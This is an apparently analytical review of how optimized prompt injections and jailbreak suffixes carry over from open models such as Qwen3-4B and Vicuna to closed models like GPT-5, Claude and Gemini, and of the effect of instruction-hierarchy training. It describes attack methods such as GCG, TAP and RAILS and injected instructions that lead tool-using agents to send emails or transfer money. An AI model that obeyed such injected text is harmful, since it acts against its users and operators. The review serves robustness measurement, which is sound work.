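# Transfer of optimized prompt injections to closed models, and the effect of instruction-hierarchy training

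## Instruction priority, prompt injection and the measurement of transfer

A prompt injection is text that leads a language model to follow instructions it should ignore, such as a line in an email that tells an AI assistant to forward its owner's files. People wrote the first injections by hand. Researchers have since built programs that search for them automatically, and some of these programs need a model whose internals the attacker can inspect. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that their makers offer them only through an interface and keep the weights (the numbers learned in training) private. An attacker may therefore develop an injection on an open model and try it on a closed one. The injection transfers if it works on the closed model without further tuning.

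Transfer first drew attention with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its maker trained it to refuse. It is less clear whether strings that override an operator's instructions transfer as often, and how training models to rank instructions by source affects this. The two kinds of attack break different rules and researchers score them differently, so much of the comparison depends on definitions.

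### Messages, roles and priority

OpenAI's models distinguish four kinds of message. A system message comes from the model's provider and holds general rules, safety guidelines and descriptions of tools. A developer message comes from whoever built the application, such as a bank setting up a help desk. A user message is what the person types. A tool message holds the output of a program the model called, such as search results, a calendar entry or the body of an email. "System prompt" is the common name for the text that a provider or operator places before the conversation. Many applications have no separate developer message, so the operator's rules go into the system message.

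Before a language model receives any messages, software joins them into one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). A template particular to each model adds special markers to show where each role's text begins and ends. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that nothing in the architecture separates the roles beyond those markers. The model processes a sentence in an email in the same way as a sentence from the operator, so it has to learn in training which roles' text takes priority.

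The ranking it should learn is the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper on training models to respect it, trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Eric Wallace and others at the company. That version had three levels, and OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy by treating each role's instructions as a set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the i-th role, counting down from the system message. Then:

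Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role narrows the choice that the roles above it left open, and any constraint that would leave no permitted response drops out.

Suppose a system message gives the model a secret PIN, 4071, and forbids revealing it. B₁ is then the set of responses that do not contain 4071. A developer message asks for all output in JSON, so B₂ is the set of JSON responses that do not contain 4071. If the user asks for the secret PIN, every response that grants the request contains 4071, so none is in B₂. The model should therefore set the request aside and decline in JSON. If the user instead asks for a dummy PIN to test a web form, a JSON reply containing 1234 satisfies all three messages, and the model should not refuse. Guo and colleagues include harmless requests of this sort in their training data and count refusals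 as failures, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever a PIN is mentioned.

The formula is cruder than the policy it represents. Read literally, it keeps or drops all of a role's requests together, so a user who asks for a poem and the PIN would be entitled to neither, although Guo and colleagues explain in words that only the conflicting instructions lapse. The formula also permits too much from tool text. Suppose a user asks who is coming to a meeting, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. The model could do both, so the intersection is not empty and the formula would allow the injected instruction. Guo and colleagues do class tool messages as untrusted input, and OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. For tool text, then, the working rule is more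 about who may give instructions at all than about which of two instructions takes priority.

The Model Spec also ranks OpenAI's own policies, giving each policy and each instruction an authority level (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). Neither users nor developers can override a small set of hard rules, but many other policies are defaults. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganized around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so experiments on somewhat older OpenAI models are still relevant to the ranking the company uses today.

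### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who tries to make the model break a rule its maker trained into it, such as refusing to help with weapons. Success is a matter of degree, since a reply can sound compliant and still be useless. In *GPT-Red*, a paper on a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) score jailbreaks with rubrics that measure how close a reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. They exclude attempts in which the attacker supplied the harmful content and only asked the model to, for example, translate it.

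A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets a rule that a provider or developer wrote into the conversation. The resulting output may be harmless in itself, such as a four-digit PIN, a banned word, or a reply in prose where the developer wanted JSON. Wallace and colleagues class these attacks as violations of the hierarchy between system and user or between developer and user. A few lines of code can often check whether an attack succeeded, for example by searching the reply for the PIN.

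In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never addresses the model directly. They plant text in a web page, document or email and wait for an agent, a model that acts through tools, to read it while doing a task for someone else. The victim is often the user. The attack breaks the rule that models should not follow instructions in material fetched by a tool, and it succeeds when the agent takes the real-world action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or transferring money.

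The categories partly overlap. OpenAI's hard safety rules belong to the same chain of command as other instructions, so a request for bomb-making help is a low-ranking instruction that conflicts with a high-ranking one. An operator can also write a safety policy into the system prompt, which Guo and colleagues treat as a way to use the hierarchy against jailbreaks. The practical difference is where the rule resides. A model learns to refuse to help with weapons from many training examples, and the refusal applies in every conversation. "Never reveal 4071" exists only in the text of one conversation, and the model has to read it, keep track of it and rank it above what comes later. A string that defeats a trained refusal may therefore have no effect on a rule given in the prompt.

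Jailbreak and injection success rates can also differ in how they are scored. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because no program can grade them objectively. They give examples in which a language model acting as judge counted an attack as successful even though the reply had obeyed the system message. Hofer and colleagues compared such a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with program checks on attacks against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The judge recognized every attack that had worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful really were. They used the judge to guide a search and took their final counts from the program checks. A jailbreak rate scored by a judge therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing as an injection rate counted by a program.

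Those program checks come from AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model handles simulated email, files, banking, travel bookings and team messaging. It pairs ordinary user tasks with malicious ones in more than 900 combinations. AgentDojo places the attack text where untrusted material would naturally appear, such as the body of a message. After the run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the malicious action took place. AgentDojo can also give the model the malicious task directly, as a user request, to test whether the model can carry it out at all.

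Much of the published evidence on transfer comes from settings where the injected string arrives in tool output, and far less concerns users who override a system prompt. An agent that sends an email because of instructions on a web page has broken a different rule from a chatbot that reveals its operator's secret, so a transfer rate for one is weak evidence about the other. It helps to check which rule each string made the model break before comparing results.

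### What an optimizer searches for

An automatic search needs a number to improve. In the formulation of Hofer and colleagues, the attacker picks a target output y\* and looks for the text x_adv that maximizes

P(y\* | x_fixed, x_adv)

the probability that the model produces y\* when it reads the attacker's text together with everything the attacker does not control: the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions. For a universal string, one meant to work across many tasks, the search maximizes the sum of these probabilities over a collection of examples.

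That probability is a proxy for the attacker's goal. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If every token of the target had a 90% chance, the model would produce a ten-token target about 35% of the time and a sixty-token target about 0.2% of the time. Jailbreak searches commonly target a short affirmative opening, which can be almost the same for any forbidden request, and rely on the model to continue complying.

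An exact tool call is a harder goal than a sentence of agreement because it has to name the right function and fill in every argument, in a syntax where one misplaced character spoils the result. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues found that searches aimed at a sentence of agreement succeeded in about 13% of attempts, and searches aimed at the literal tool call in about 5%. When they counted the tasks on which at least one attempt worked, the gap narrowed to roughly 35% against 30%. But aiming for agreement only helps if the model then makes the tool call, and a model can say it will send an email without sending it.

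Making a model break one specific rule looks harder still, for a different reason. The output that would break the rule depends on the system prompt, which the attacker may not have seen. If the rule protects a PIN, for example, an attacker who doesn't know the PIN can't optimize for its digits. Even if the model agrees to reveal the PIN, it may give the wrong number. Hofer and colleagues describe a related difficulty in attacking agents. Their best attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, while jailbreak papers often report rates above 80%. They attribute the difference to the need for particular tool calls with precise arguments. That is plausible, but the jailbreak figures come from other models and tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

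Two search methods recur in the literature. One is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method, meaning it needs the model's weights. It uses gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would alter the output, to pick promising token substitutions. It then tests a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting strings mostly read as gibberish. In the agent experiments of Hofer and colleagues, the optimized tokens surround the attacker's request, which stays in plain words.

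Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a black-box method that needs only the target's replies. One language model writes several candidate attacks, the target responds to them, and a second model, the judge, scores the responses. TAP discards the lowest-scoring candidates, and the attacking model revises the rest. TAP optimizes the judge's score instead of P(y\*), and the attacks it produces are readable prose. Attack models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, can optimize a third quantity, whether the attack passes the success check.

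### Measuring transfer

TAP can run directly against a closed model and adapt its search to that model's replies, so its success there is not transfer. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI's GPT-5, the TAP results come from direct attacks, while the GCG results come from attacks transferred from open models. Only the GCG results are evidence of what an attacker can achieve without repeated access to the target.

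The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal was achieved. Authors do not always use the term that way. Wallace and colleagues use it in one experiment for the share of test cases in which at least one attack worked, and in another for the average across attempts. The two can lie far apart. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

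1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

so a string that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini by hand, the attackers succeeded in 1.5% of attempts but on 36.2% of tasks, after an average of about 33 attempts per task.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because injections succeed easily on some tasks and never on others. Hofer and colleagues report both the average success rate and Success@4, the share of cases in which at least one of four attempts worked. Against GPT-5, TAP strings written for individual tasks averaged 4.5% and universal TAP strings averaged 4.7%, but their Success@4 rates were about 14% and 30%, respectively. The universal strings worked on about twice as many tasks, but less reliably on each.

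The natural summary of transfer is the retained share, which is the success rate on the target model divided by the success rate on the source model, where the string was developed. It depends heavily on which strings are included. Hofer and colleagues transferred only GCG strings that had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. The selected single-task strings succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, compared with 23.0% for single-task GCG as a whole. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, the selected strings succeeded 24.7% of the time, a retained share of 40%. This selection is sensible because a string that fails on the source model provides little information about transfer. However, the 40% describes only successful strings and would overstate what an attacker gets from an average run of the search.

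A further correction concerns the plain request. Some models obey an injected instruction with no optimized text around it. Hofer and colleagues found that a bare imperative sentence succeeded about 25% of the time in AgentDojo's messaging tasks and about 20% in its banking tasks, and almost never in the other two domains. If a target model would have obeyed the bare sentence anyway, the optimized string deserves no credit for its obedience. Invented figures for one source model and two targets show how much this can matter:

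| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the plain request | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| Success with the optimized string | 60% | 9% | 9% |
| Gain from the string | 40 points | 3 points | 0 points |
| Retained share | | 15% | 15% |
| Retained share of the gain | | 7.5% | 0% |

Both targets have a retained share of 15% (9 divided by 60). The string added nothing on target B, where the plain request succeeded just as often. On target A it added 3 points, or 7.5% of the 40 points it had added on the source. Even those 3 points may be due to chance, because they reflect 18 successes versus 12, with 200 attempts in each condition, and the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points either way.

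An injection's success rate can also be low because the target model is unable to carry out the attacker's request, such as sending an email, even when a user asks for the same thing. In the tests of Hofer and colleagues, Google's Gemma3-4B resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at the users' ordinary tasks. They suspect that some of its resistance came from an inability to follow complicated tool instructions.

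## How well harmful-content jailbreak strings transfer to closed models

Optimized strings owe their reputation for easy transfer to jailbreaks, and mostly to one paper from July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG and used it to find suffixes, strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They optimized each suffix on 25 requests at once. Two suffixes came from separate runs on a pair of Vicuna models, which are open chat models trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A third came from a run that added two Guanaco models, also open, and a fourth combined the other three. They then tried the suffixes on five closed models with 388 new requests. The success rates, in percent, were:

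| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, from Vicuna (better of two runs) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row counts a request as broken if at least one of the four suffixes worked, and the paper's best-known figures use this count. Google's PaLM 2 had more chances to fail than the other models. Its replies varied between runs, so Zou and colleagues sampled eight per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of the eight was, or up to 32 replies per request across the four suffixes.

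The paper reports inconsistent totals. Its text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The discrepancy matters most for GPT-4, where it affects whether the attack succeeded on more or less than half of the requests. The table is the most detailed account, so its figures are safer to use.

Single suffixes transferred well to the GPT models, though less well than the bottom row suggests. A suffix optimized only on the smaller Vicuna succeeded on 98% of new requests to that model. If we take 98% as the success rate on the source model, single suffixes kept very roughly 30% to 50% of their success on the two GPT models. Few requests succeeded without a suffix, so the suffixes account for most of the successes. Almost all attacks on Claude 2 failed, so transfer already depended heavily on the target model in 2023. Zou and colleagues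 suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

### Re-tests of the claim that such strings are universal

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on a wider set of open models. By "universal" they mean that a string works across models, not only across requests. They ran GCG three times on each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, then tested the resulting strings on 13 open models. They measured the gain over the plain request, using Llama-Guard, a classifier Meta built to detect harmful content, to judge the replies.

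The strings transferred to some models, such as Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Transfer should have been easier in this test because it reused the requests from the search. The three resistant models had all been trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models trained only to imitate example replies tended to be more vulnerable, though one of them, OpenChat-3.5, also resisted.

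Strings optimized on one of the resistant models, Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B, failed on the other. But strings optimized on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer.

Meade and colleagues also found large differences between runs. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success on new requests for Llama-2-7B. With the original scoring method, three new runs averaged 38.0%, and the best reached 59.7%. A published rate for one suffix may therefore depend a good deal on luck.

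On closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give these results little weight because a company may have blocked known attacks, and outsiders cannot see what filters or system prompts surround its model. Blocking is a realistic concern here because Zou and colleagues had shown their preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The re-test is good evidence against reliable transfer across models in general, but it does not contradict the original finding about GPT-3.5.

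Later work on open models also found that strings can transfer poorly between closely related models. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave GCG one minute of search per request on Vicuna-7B. The resulting strings succeeded 73.7% of the time on that model but only 5.2% of the time on Vicuna-13B, whereas Zou and colleagues had found that strings from the smaller Vicuna nearly always worked on larger ones. The short search makes the comparison with Zou and colleagues' result a loose one. However, under the same time limit, Lian and colleagues' own attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 87.9% on Vicuna-13B, so the choice of method clearly matters.

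### Newer attacks on closed models

In Lian and colleagues' attack, any reply counts as a success if a classifier marks it as carrying out the harmful request. The reply does not need a fixed affirmative opening, and the text added to the request stays readable. They developed prompts on open models such as DeepSeek R1 8B and Llama 3 and tried them on two OpenAI models. The requests came from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. It has a "standard" set and a "contextual" set, whose requests come with background material such as a piece of code.

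In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept GCG's basic approach but changed the search objective to penalize refusals and replies that begin by agreeing but turn out to be harmless. They optimized one suffix on Vicuna-7B and tested it unchanged on four closed models, then did the same with ordinary GCG for comparison.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which searches without gradients. It makes random token changes and keeps those that raise the probability of the desired opening of the reply. RAILS needs the source models' output probabilities but not their weights, and it can combine models that divide text into tokens differently, which is difficult for gradient methods. On Llama 2, a basic version of the search did about as well as GCG for the same amount of computing (42% against 45%), so a search can be effective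 without gradients.

| Attack | Strings tried | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, run by Xu and colleagues | One for all requests | 30% | 0% | 4% (Flash) |
| TAO-Attack, Xu and colleagues | One for all requests | 82% | 8% | 6% (Flash) |
| Lian and colleagues, standard requests | Developed per request | 82.5% | 20.0% | |
| Lian and colleagues, contextual requests | Developed per request | 93.0% | 69.0% | |
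| RAILS, Nurlanov and colleagues | Up to 20 per request | 82.9% | 22.0% | 51.2% (Pro) |

With the contextual requests excluded, three different kinds of attack had success rates of 82% or 83% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but none exceeded 22% on GPT-4 Turbo. TAO-Attack's suffix succeeded only 4% of the time on Gemini 2 Flash, the newest of its four targets. These low rates may be slightly too high, because Xu and colleagues' test set included the 25 requests they had used in the search.

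Their GCG run reached 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the 34.3% that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 for a single suffix from Vicuna. On GPT-4 it reached 0%, compared with 34.5% in the 2023 paper. The later test used a newer version of GPT-4 and a stricter judge, so the change in model may not explain the whole drop.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was an easy target even without an attack. Lian and colleagues report that it complied with 35.0% of the standard requests and 62.0% of the contextual ones when they were asked plainly. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 7.0% and 20.0%. Subtracting them changes the picture considerably:

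| | Plain request | With the attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | 35.0% | 82.5% | 47.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, contextual | 62.0% | 93.0% | 31.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 7.0% | 20.0% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, contextual | 20.0% | 69.0% | 49.0 points |

The 69.0% on GPT-4 Turbo is a stronger result than the 93.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it is the main exception to the generally weak transfer to GPT-4 Turbo. On the standard requests, the new attack did no better than a transferred GCG attack, which scored 21.0%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo's contextual requests, the GCG attack scored 54.5%, so those requests succeeded less often with the GCG strings than without them.

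Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) tested the newest closed targets. Their paper, *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, studies systems that use test-time scaling, in which a model drafts several answers and a selection procedure chooses among them. Their attack, RefDiv, evolves prompts that make the drafts both similar and harmful, leaving few safe answers to choose from. They took prompts that had worked on open models and tried them on five closed ones: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The o3-mini and Gemini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

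Some prompts succeeded on every target. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable and o3-mini was generally the least. The highest success rate on o3-mini was 34%, from prompts developed on Llama 3.1-8B, where the attack had worked on 46.5% of requests. Nahin and colleagues transferred only the successful prompts, so the 34% corresponds to about 16% of all requests, assuming the discarded prompts would also have failed on o3-mini. Prompts from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B had succeeded almost every time on those models but transferred less well, so a high success rate on the source model can just mean that the model was easy to break.

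### Conditions that differ from injection tests

Researchers have since used GCG for prompt injections too, but four differences between the experiments make those results hard to compare with the jailbreak rates above.

Jailbreak studies often optimize on several source models together, while Hofer and colleagues took their transferred injections from Qwen3-4B. Using more sources seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than the papers suggest. When Zou and colleagues added the Guanaco models, success rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Some of this could be luck, since each condition had only one or two runs and Meade and colleagues found that results vary between runs. Nurlanov and colleagues call using sources with different tokenizers "the key driver of transferability", citing a rise from 12.2% to 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Their percentages fit a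 test set of 41 requests, which would mean a rise from five successes to nine, and that could easily be chance.

The number of tries varies even more. RAILS and TAO-Attack have nearly identical rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but RAILS had up to 20 tries per request and TAO-Attack had one. On GPT-4 Turbo, RAILS succeeded on 22.0% of requests within 20 tries, and TAO-Attack succeeded on 8% with a single try. If tries were independent, a string that worked 1.2% of the time would reach 22.0% within 20 tries. Real tries are seldom independent, so the true rate per try may be higher, but TAO-Attack's string could still be the stronger one. Hofer and colleagues' injection tests used four tries.

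Judges differ in what they accept as harmful. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, and Meade and colleagues describe that scoring as a search for stock refusal phrases. Such a search can pass a reply that agrees to help but then provides nothing useful. In HarmBench figures reproduced by Lian and colleagues, the method agreed with people about 70% of the time. Llama-Guard, the judge in Meade and colleagues' re-test, agreed with people about 67% of the time, so both sides of that dispute used imprecise judges. GPT-4 reached 88% agreement, and HarmBench's own classifier reached 93%.

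Even a good judge can give misleading scores if the attack was selected to satisfy it. Lian and colleagues guided their search with HarmBench's classifier and scored the results under HarmBench's protocol, so some of their successes may exploit the classifier's mistakes. Nurlanov and colleagues chose candidates with one classifier and scored the results with another. Xu and colleagues went further, using a phrase check, then GPT-4 Turbo, then human confirmation. None of these methods is as objective as AgentDojo's program checks.

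Finally, most of the closed targets are old. Nurlanov and colleagues published in January 2026, but their two GPT targets are versions from November 2023. Nahin and colleagues' targets are more recent, but all predate GPT-5, on which Hofer and colleagues tested injections. Age is an imperfect guide to resistance, since Claude 2 withstood attacks in 2023 that might have worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash two years later. But if a jailbreak works on GPT-3.5 Turbo and an injection fails on GPT-5, the difference may be due entirely to the newer model. A fair comparison would try both kinds of string on the same closed model, with the same source models and number of attempts.

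## Gradient-optimized injections carried from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

Hofer and colleagues published the most direct test of transfer for agents that use tools in June 2026. They optimized GCG strings on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. The strings often worked on three larger Qwen models but almost never on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was in between.

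### Design

The main study used 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. In each of AgentDojo's four domains, Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four malicious ones, and paired each user task with each malicious one. They searched for single-task strings on one pair at a time and for universal strings on 18 pairs at once. The 18 pairs excluded the travel domain, which they held back to test the strings on unfamiliar tasks. They ran each search from four random starting points, called seeds, and tried each string six times because an agent may act differently on the same input.

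The transfer test used 20 pairs, spread over all four domains, on which strings had succeeded at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. With four seeds per pair and six runs per seed, each kind of string had up to 480 runs on each target. AgentDojo's program checks determined which runs counted as successes. The agents had no filters or other added defenses.

### Results by target model

The retained share for universal strings on Qwen3-32B, for example, is 36.0 / 47.5 = 76%.

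| Model | Single-task strings | Retained share | Universal strings | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | | 47.5% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |
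| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |

Universal strings kept more of their success than single-task strings on every Qwen model. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimizing over many tasks helps a search find patterns that hold up more widely. They may be right, but the universal results come from at most four strings. *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), the master's thesis from which the paper grew, attributes universal GCG's strong result on Qwen3-4B to a single, unusually effective string. One universal string in the thesis succeeded 53.3% of the time, while the average for universal GCG was 25.2%. If both figures cover the same tasks, that string produced about half of all the successes. The 76% may therefore be due more to one lucky search than to a general advantage of universal strings.

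The shares within the Qwen family also don't account for how often the plain malicious request works without optimized text around it, which Hofer and colleagues do not report for the larger Qwen models. This could matter a lot, because choosing pairs on which the attack had worked probably favors tasks where the plain request works too. If the plain request succeeded 20% of the time on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B (an invented figure), the universal strings would have kept 58% of their gain over it (16.0 points out of 27.5), but the single-task strings only 11% (4.7 points out of 41.3). Some of what looks like transfer between Qwen models could be a tendency they share to follow instructions in tool output.

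### The plain request on GPT-5

For GPT-5 the correction is available. The thesis describes an earlier transfer test on all 80 pairs, without selecting strings that had worked, and gives the success of the plain request and of the request surrounded by random tokens:

| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Request with random tokens | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Request with single-task GCG string | 23.0% | 0.9% |
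| Request with universal GCG string | 25.2% | 1.3% |

The GCG figures for GPT-5 average over strings developed on Qwen3-4B and on Gemma3-4B. (The 2026 paper puts universal GCG on Qwen3-4B at 24.1% instead of 25.2%.)

Optimization roughly doubled the success rate of the plain request on Qwen3-4B but made no visible difference on GPT-5. The plain request ran four times on each pair and succeeded on GPT-5 in 1.2% of runs, or about four of 320. The GCG rates were within a few tenths of a percentage point of that. Every success of a transferred string on GPT-5 came in the messaging tasks, where the single-task strings succeeded 3.9% of the time, the universal strings 4.1%, and the plain request 3.8%.

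So "below 2%" if anything overstates transfer to GPT-5. A retained share computed from these figures would be around 5%, nearly all of it from requests that GPT-5 sometimes obeyed without the optimized tokens. There is no such control for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with rates below 2%, the tokens can't have added much.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only closed model where the effect of the optimization may have transferred. Its 7.7% success rate would be about 37 successes in 480 runs, compared with about 9 for the single-task strings. If Gemini had only been following the plain request inside the strings, the single-task strings should have worked about as well.

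The caution about small numbers applies even more here, because runs that share a string or a task tend to succeed or fail together. The 480 runs therefore provide much less information than 480 independent trials would. For example, the average would still be 7.7% if one of the four universal strings had worked 31% of the time and the other three had never worked. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other closed models do. It is equally possible that Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest target of the four, as it was among the closed models in Nahin and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

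Gemini 2.5 Flash's low attack success rates don't show that it is generally robust either, because a trained attack model in *Learning to Inject* (2026) succeeded against it in most attempts on AgentDojo. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also no longer current. By fall 2026, fewer than 1% of replayed human-written injections succeeded against recent Gemini models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

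### Model family or general robustness

Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG strings are largely specific to a model family, and that differences in architecture and training hinder transfer more than differences in size do. The Qwen results do rule out size as the whole explanation, since the strings still succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

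The evidence for a family boundary is weaker, because every target outside the Qwen family was also a closed model from a leading lab. Strings might fail on GPT-5 because it is not a Qwen model, or because it resists injections of all kinds. Testing the strings on a small open model from another maker would help separate these explanations. Gemma3-4B was in the main study, but Hofer and colleagues do not report trying the Qwen strings on it. I expect both explanations to be partly right, because jailbreak strings in Meade and colleagues' re-test transferred to some open models but not to others.

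According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its small models, including Qwen3-4B, partly by having them match the output probabilities of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. At least one of the larger Qwen models used as transfer targets had therefore taught the source model. A student that imitates its teacher closely may pick up some of the same weaknesses. Zou and colleagues offered a similar explanation for transfer from Vicuna to the GPT models. Hofer and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and transfer might be lower between two Qwen models that had not learned from each other.

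The gap between Qwen and the closed models also appears with attacks that aren't gibberish strings. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

### How strong the source strings were

There is reason to doubt that the strings were strong to begin with, which makes any failure to transfer less informative. Hofer and colleagues compared ordinary GCG with a version that picks token substitutions at random instead of following gradients. On the messaging and workspace tasks, random search succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B and gradient search about 25%. At least one of four attempts worked on about 67% of pairs with random search and 50% with gradient search. Hofer warns in the thesis that both methods vary a lot between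 runs, so random search may not be better. But the gradients evidently helped little, which fits the finding of Nurlanov and colleagues that a gradient-free search matched GCG on jailbreaks.

The thesis also compares how close each search came to its target output with how well the resulting string worked. Of 608 searches on Qwen3-4B, a total that seems to include the random variant and other comparison runs, 126 produced a string that worked at least once. In 103 of those cases, the search had not reached its target. Hofer suggests that the attacker's plain request can be enough by itself. Optimization still mattered. Across both open models, the nine searches that came closest to their target produced strings with a 44% success rate, compared with 17% for the 630 that ended furthest away, which made up more than three quarters of all the searches.

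The transfer test left out the weakest cases, the pairs on which the strings had failed, but the remaining strings may still be poorly optimized. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticize testing defenses with fixed strings or computationally weak optimization, and they found gradient methods the least effective of the attacks they ran on AgentDojo. Low transfer of GCG strings is therefore weak evidence about what other attacks could do.

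The seven-target test also used only one, small source model. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that strings optimized on several models together might transfer better across families. They leave that question open, along with whether the gap will persist as open models approach the capabilities of closed ones. *ObliInjection* (2025) tests several source models, but its injections change a written answer instead of triggering a tool call. Its best result on GPT-4o without any access to that model was 24%. That is well above the rates on GPT-5, but the older target and the easier goal could account for the difference.

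### Attacking GPT-5 directly

The automated attack TAP, run directly against GPT-5, had an average success rate of 4.5% with single-task strings and 4.7% with universal ones. Both rates are a little over 3 points higher than the plain request's 1.2%, while transferred GCG gave no improvement over the plain request.

The difference is much larger when measured by the number of task pairs on which an attack worked at least once in four attempts. Single-task TAP succeeded on roughly 11 of the 80 pairs (about 14%), and universal TAP succeeded on 24 (30%). In the thesis, the transferred GCG strings succeeded on only two or three pairs, even though success with a string from either source model counted.

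The comparison does not show how much access to the target helped, because TAP also beat GCG on the source model. On Qwen3-4B, where both attacks had all the access they needed, universal TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and universal GCG 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues do not report trying TAP strings developed on Qwen3-4B against GPT-5, a test that would show how much of TAP's advantage came from querying the target and how much from writing readable prose.

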